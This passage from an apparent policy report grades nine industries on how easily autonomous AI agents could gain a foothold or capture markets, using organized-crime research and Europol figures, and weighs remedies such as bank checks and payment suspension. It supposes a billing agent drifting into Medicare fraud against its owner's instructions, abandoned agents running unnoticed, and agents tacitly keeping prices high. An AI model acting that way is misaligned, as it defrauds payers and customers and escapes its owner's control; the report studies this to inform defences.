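An honest supplier could also hand its billing to an agent. Suppose the company earns $20 on each patient's monthly catheter order after paying for the goods and delivery. An agent that costs $40 a day, as in the earlier break-even example, would need 62 regular patients to cover its costs in a 31-day month. Repeat orders make this income steadier than a gift shop's. But new patients usually come through doctors, and Medicare restricts cold calls, so the agent couldn't rely on phoning people to find them.

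The risk here is the drift toward illegal work that Qu and colleagues describe. An agent that handles refills could start billing for supplies that patients no longer need. If the owner had died or stopped paying attention, the claims could continue until a patient complained, an auditor asked for the records or the enrolment lapsed. No documented case of this exists, but an agent would need far less capability to do this than to set up a fraud from nothing. An owner who noticed the agent disobeying instructions could stop it by cutting off its access to the billing system.

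Even a very successful fraud would not capture this market. The Gold Rush companies billed for billions of dollars but gained no power over prices, which Medicare sets, and had no way to keep other suppliers out. Fraud in the industry did lead Medicare to close the market to new suppliers temporarily, which protected existing suppliers from new competitors.

| Point | Medical equipment suppliers |
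|---|---|
| Ease of entry | Medium: checks on new suppliers are strict, but criminals have bought enrolled companies |
| Fragmentation | Probably high |
| Inelastic demand | High: patients pay little or nothing, though suppliers can't set the price |
| Weak regulator | Medium: good at stopping conspicuous fraud, weaker at checking need and delivery before paying |
| Can software do the whole job? | No: it can handle orders and billing, but people must own the company, meet inspectors and deliver goods |
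| Can money arrive without a named person? | No, though the named owner may be a nominee |
| Who can expel a trader? | Medicare, which can also stop payments, and the bank |

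## The industries compared

This report has graded seven industries on the same seven points, four of which come from research on organized crime. The value of the grades depends on how well such indicators have predicted where criminals go.

### How well the indicators predict infiltration

The broadest evidence comes from the ARIEL study of five European countries. Savona and Berlusconi searched court files, police reports, academic studies and newspapers for criminal groups in legitimate businesses between 2005 and 2013, and collected 2,380 references. Each reference records one group in one sector, so a police report about a Naples clan that owned a transport company and a meat wholesaler counted twice. About 2,280 references named a sector, which gives these rough shares:

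| Sector | Share of references |
|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade; hotels, bars and restaurants; construction | More than 8% each |
| Transport; real estate; clubs and gambling | About 6% to 8% each |
| Waste and scrap; finance and insurance | About 3% to 5.5% each |
| Manufacturing; hospitals and residential care; IT services | About 3% or less each |

Sectors with many references tended to have small firms, simple technology, little foreign investment and little competition. Albanese, by contrast, had put the highest risk in open markets. New York's carters fit both descriptions, because they were small and numerous but did not compete. Criminal groups may also cause the lack of competition, by entering a market and stopping the firms there from competing.

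Savona and Berlusconi did not test ease of entry or inelastic demand against these counts. They list low entry barriers and weak regulation as risk factors based on case studies and earlier research. Of the four main indicators, only fragmentation was tested statistically, and the result was mixed.

Criminal groups turned up often in industries with simple technology, such as construction and restaurants, and seldom in IT services. The link with simple technology may not hold for AI agents, because IT services is where an agent would have the least trouble doing the work.

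The study also examined 299 infiltrated firms from 70 case studies. The researchers found usable accounts for 66 of the firms and paired each with a legitimate firm of similar size in the same line of business. The infiltrated firms had significantly less net financial debt, probably because criminals with cash don't need bank loans. No other measure of how the firms financed themselves differed significantly. Lower debt might help an auditor recognize an infiltrated firm, but it is little help in predicting which firm criminals will enter next, because only 12 of the 66 had accounts from before the criminals arrived. Both firms in each pair came from the same sector, so the comparison also can't explain why criminals prefer one industry to another.

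Lavezzi (2008), in *Economic Structure and Vulnerability to Organised Crime*, found that Sicily had more small, low-technology firms tied to one place than other Italian regions, and a larger public sector. Small firms may be easier to extort because criminals can easily see what they earn, and therefore what they can pay. Criminals also usually have only one owner to deal with, and few employees who might talk. This reasoning is convincing, but the Mafia may itself have kept Sicilian firms small by scaring off investors. The reasoning also explains extortion, which is different from entering a market. The point about employees matters most for AI agents, because a business with no staff has nobody to report what it does.

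Europol, the EU's police agency, has published more recent figures. Morucci (2024), in *More than 80 per cent of the most dangerous criminal networks*, reports that 86% of the networks Europol considered most threatening used legal businesses. Of all the networks, 63% owned firms, infiltrated them or colluded with key people in them, 16% worked through lower-level employees, and 7% used firms without their knowledge. Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) put the share using legal businesses at 85% of 731 networks.

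These figures are shares of criminal networks, not of firms, so they don't measure how likely a restaurant or trucking company is to have a criminal owner. Europol names cash-intensive businesses, logistics, and real estate and construction as the sectors most at risk, without giving a percentage for each. It also reports that drug-related networks account for most of the abuse. These networks need trucks, warehouses and somewhere to put cash, while an AI agent selling reports or software needs none of these.

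### Infiltration that nobody found

All these figures count only detected infiltration. Suppose two industries have 1,000 firms each. Criminals control 50 firms in the first and 100 in the second, but police detect 40% of the cases in the first and 10% in the second. The records will list 20 infiltrated firms in the first industry and 10 in the second, even though criminals control twice as many firms in the second.

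The ARIEL counts seem to have this problem. Italy supplied 1,305 of the references, far more than any other country, but that is about 22 per million inhabitants, compared with about 36 in both the Netherlands and Slovenia. Those higher rates probably reflect differences in how police, researchers and journalists documented organised crime, rather than a worse problem than Italy's. Savona and Berlusconi themselves warn that the counts may partly reflect attention.

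Using risk indicators can also produce evidence that seems to confirm them. Riehle (2025), in *Abuse of Legal Business Structures through Criminal Networks*, notes that Europol wants indicators that identify vulnerable companies. If police search first in the industries these indicators flag, they will find more cases there, even if those industries are no more affected than others.

Some industries that look vulnerable have few known cases of criminal infiltration. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *The infiltration of organised crime groups into lawful occupations and industries* lists waste management among Australia's vulnerable industries, but notes that the Australian Institute of Criminology had seen no "concerted influence" of organized crime there. It also cites a 1999 inquiry that saw potential for infiltration in hotel gambling but received no evidence of it. The lack of evidence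 could mean that criminals stayed away or that nobody caught them.

Cases involving AI agents are harder to detect, because an abandoned agent that pays its bills and satisfies its customers gives nobody a reason to investigate. The known cases come mostly from companies that publicized their own agents and from prosecutors who caught human criminals. Quiet footholds are therefore probably undercounted, though nobody can say by how much. Capture should be easier to notice because it raises what customers pay, but New York's cartel lasted about forty years even though officials suspected it from the start.

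The indicators are thus a reasonable checklist of what would help or stop an entrant, but nobody has shown that they can predict how many will enter.

### Nine industries in one table

Two industries with high barriers give the seven cases something to stand against.

The United States had fewer than 4,500 insured banks at the end of 2024, and the four largest held more than a third of the industry's assets. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, but fewer than 20 opened each year from 2010 to 2024. Federal regulators have normally expected a new bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its assets for its first three years, so one planning to reach $250 million in assets would need at least $20 million.

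A company must usually complete years of clinical trials before it can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new prescription drug. The application fee alone was more than $4 million in 2025. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024.

High barriers to entry protect companies already in an industry, and can let one company raise prices far more than a carter or freight broker could alone. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals bought the American rights to Daraprim, an old drug for a parasitic infection, for $55 million. It raised the price from less than $20 a pill to $750. The FDA did not approve a generic version until 2020, and a federal court later found that the company had illegally delayed its competitors.

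In the table, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and H always means more open. The grades for ease of entry assume a human applicant with ordinary credit.

| Industry | Ease of entry | Fragmentation | Inelastic demand | Weak regulator | Remote work | Payment without a name | Hard to expel | Foothold | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste collection, New York, 2026 | L | L | H | M | L | L | L | Low | Medium, by existing carters |
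| Company formation, US | H | H | H | H | M | L | M | Medium | Low |
| Small shops | M | H | L | M | L | L | L | Low | Low |
| Freelance projects | H | H | L | M | M | L | M | High | Low |
| Crypto services for agents | H | H | L | H | H | H | M | Medium | Low |
| Freight brokerage | H | H | H | M | M | L | L | Medium | Low |
| Medical equipment | M | H | H | M | L | L | L | Low | Low |
| Retail banking | L | M | M | L | M | L | L | Low | Medium, by existing banks |
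| Prescription drugs | L | L | H | L | L | L | L | Low | High, by existing makers |

Paid surveys would get nearly the same grades as freelance projects, except that software can do all of the survey work. Phone apps are an easier business to enter than shops and need less physical work, but the agent that tried to expand an app earned nothing.

The foothold verdict applies to an agent with a real person's name behind it. Without that name, the verdict would be low in every industry except crypto. The capture verdict applies to any AI-run enterprise, including an established firm that hands its decisions to agents.

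Both verdicts come from the evidence in each case, not from counting letter grades. Crypto services have the most H grades, but the typical seller earns far too little to keep an agent running, so the foothold verdict is only medium. Freelance work gets the only high foothold verdict, which relies on test scores and estimated costs because no agent has published its accounts. The low capture verdicts for freelance work and crypto apply to sellers. The platforms and payment companies that sellers depend on are in a much stronger position.

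The industries most open to capture are all hard to enter. In waste collection, banking and drugs, AI would gain market power if existing companies used it to set prices or run the business. An outside agent would have to buy its way in, as Turing Pharmaceuticals did, and would need millions of dollars and a person to sign the contracts.

### How the weights change the order

Adding up grades is a bad way to judge an industry, but a total can show how much an industry's rank depends on which questions are asked. One such total counts L as 0, M as 1 and H as 2, and gives the three added questions the same combined weight as the four older indicators.

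Medical equipment and crypto services start level, with 6 points out of 8 on the older indicators:

Medical equipment: 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, or 75%

Crypto services: 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, or 75%

Medical equipment scores 0 out of 6 on the added questions. Software can't deliver the goods or meet an inspector, the money goes to a named owner, and Medicare can expel the supplier. Crypto services score 5, losing one point because a stablecoin issuer can freeze the proceeds. These scores lower the average for medical equipment to 38% and raise the average for crypto services to 79%.

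| Industry | Older indicators | Added questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto services | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Company formation | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Freight brokerage | 88% | 17% | 52% |
| Freelance projects | 63% | 33% | 48% |
| Medical equipment | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Small shops | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Retail banking | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| Waste collection | 38% | 0% | 19% |
| Prescription drugs | 25% | 0% | 13% |

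Crypto overtakes company formation and freight, and medical equipment falls from joint third to fifth. Weighting all seven points equally produces the same order, except that waste and banking tie. Freight's position is less secure because its H for demand describes trucking as a whole over a few weeks. A single broker would get an L, and with that rating freight would fall behind freelance work.

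The new order suits agents better, but it still doesn't match the foothold verdicts, because none of the seven points covers how an unknown seller finds customers. Saul and Luna, the agents that ran an app and a shop, failed largely because they couldn't find any. Criminologists had less need to consider this problem, because a mafia can pressure customers and a fraudster can invent them. Access to customers may matter more to an honest agent than any of the seven points.

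### How agents differ from mafias

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough to explain what AI agents do to and with one another. Whether the indicators are enough for AI agents depends on which difference between agents and humans is being considered.

Mafias have local ties. According to Riehle, the businesses that criminal networks abuse usually have to be close to their operations, and Europol reports that 86% of the networks have leaders in their main country of activity or the home country of their key members. An agent can work from anywhere, so ease of entry is a stronger indicator where the work is remote, because agents everywhere can use an opening in any one country. It is a weaker indicator in trades that depend on personal trust, such as Antwerp's diamond market, where a low registration fee would not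 help a stranger.

If an agent can't threaten violence to hold a cartel together, fragmentation is a weaker sign that an industry is open to capture, and mainly makes the market easier for the agent to enter. Lavezzi's argument about small firms also loses much of its force, since it concerns whom criminals can intimidate. Europol's figures suggest that being unable to threaten violence matters less for gaining a foothold. Most of the criminal networks use legal businesses, while more than 70% of those that use violence are linked to drug trafficking, and they usually direct it at rival networks.

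Ease of entry matters more when copying costs little, because an operator who has built one working business can start a hundred. Copying also makes measured fragmentation less reliable, since those hundred businesses may have one owner. It makes a competent gatekeeper more valuable too, because copies share the same weaknesses. A platform that learns to recognize one copy can expel them all on the same day, whereas police who arrest one mafia boss still have to find the next.

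An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an office worker. This makes the weak-regulator indicator more important, because an annual inspection covers a smaller share of what the business does. The extra hours help most in industries such as freight, where work is always waiting, and least in businesses such as gift shops, which have little to do at night. Constant activity also leaves a long record, and a sudden burst of activity can attract attention, as it did at Medicare.

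Fear of prison also deters only the people who use the agent or lend it a name. This again makes a weak regulator a stronger indicator that an industry is open to capture, because enforcement has to rely more on detection and expulsion.

Campedelli also distinguishes between departing from accepted norms, breaking a rule, and committing a crime. Two agents that keep prices high without an explicit agreement may only be departing from norms. Their conduct would not appear in crime statistics, although their customers would pay as much as under a cartel.

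### Where remedies act

A government can intervene when a company registers, opens an account, looks for customers, or gets paid, or it can act through a regulator that watches the whole industry.

| Where it acts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Can reveal that many companies have one owner | A person can lend a genuine identity |
| Bank | Stops an agent with no human behind it | May not notice that an owner has died, and does not cover crypto |
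| Platform | Can expel a trader immediately | Has little reason to act while customers are satisfied |
| Payer | Can stop the money before it leaves | Exists only where a third party pays or holds the funds |
| Regulator | Can change the rules for a whole market | Often slow, and may protect existing firms |

Payers have the best record against fraud, as Medicare showed when it suspended payments. Checks by banks are the most useful barrier to an agent acting alone. Neither does much about high prices. In New York, waste hauling prices fell after the city made it easier for customers to switch haulers.

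The registry is the weakest of the five by itself, but the others need its information about who owns what.

Expelling traders one at a time rarely rids a market of them. Of the 821 criminal networks on Europol's list in 2024, 76% had dropped off by the end of 2025, partly because of police work, but Europol added 533 new ones over the same period. It concludes that police should keep pursuing them but governments must also remove the weaknesses the networks exploit. This applies even more to agents, which are much cheaper to replace than a criminal network.

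### What higher barriers cost honest firms

Closing those weaknesses usually means making entry harder, which burdens small firms most. A compliance cost of $10,000 a year is 10% of revenue for a firm with $100,000 in sales and 0.1% for a firm with $10 million. A freight broker's bond costs about $3,000 a year. A newcomer who earns $260 a load and handles two loads a week works almost six weeks to pay for it.

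Customers also pay if the rule reduces competition. Suppose a strict licence prevents $1 million a year of fraud in an industry with $120 million in annual sales. If it also drives out enough small firms to raise prices by 2%, customers pay an extra $2.4 million a year, more than twice what the licence saves. New York has accepted this kind of risk in its waste zones.

Doing nothing about infiltration also hurts honest firms. The Victorian Law Reform Commission points out that infiltration can raise barriers to entry, because insurers and lenders charge more in an industry with a bad reputation and governments respond with new licences. Criminal firms can also undercut honest ones by using stolen goods or running at a loss. A small firm may therefore gain from a well-designed check even though it has to pay for it.

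The design of an entry rule matters more than its strictness. A $3,000 bond for each company costs an honest broker with one company $3,000 and an operator with 100 companies $300,000. Proof of identity is even less of a burden on honest owners, who provide it once, and it lets officials count how many companies each person has. Criminals will still recruit people to pose as owners, but each recruit adds to their costs. A flat ban on new entrants, such as Medicare's, shuts out honest applicants along with the operator of 100 companies.

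Rules that help customers leave a supplier burden small firms the least. New York's right to cancel a contract cost a newcomer nothing and gave it customers to compete for. Such rules do little against fraud, and an honest agent could enter the market as easily as anyone else. But they make it hard for any firm to keep prices high, whether a person or an agent runs it.
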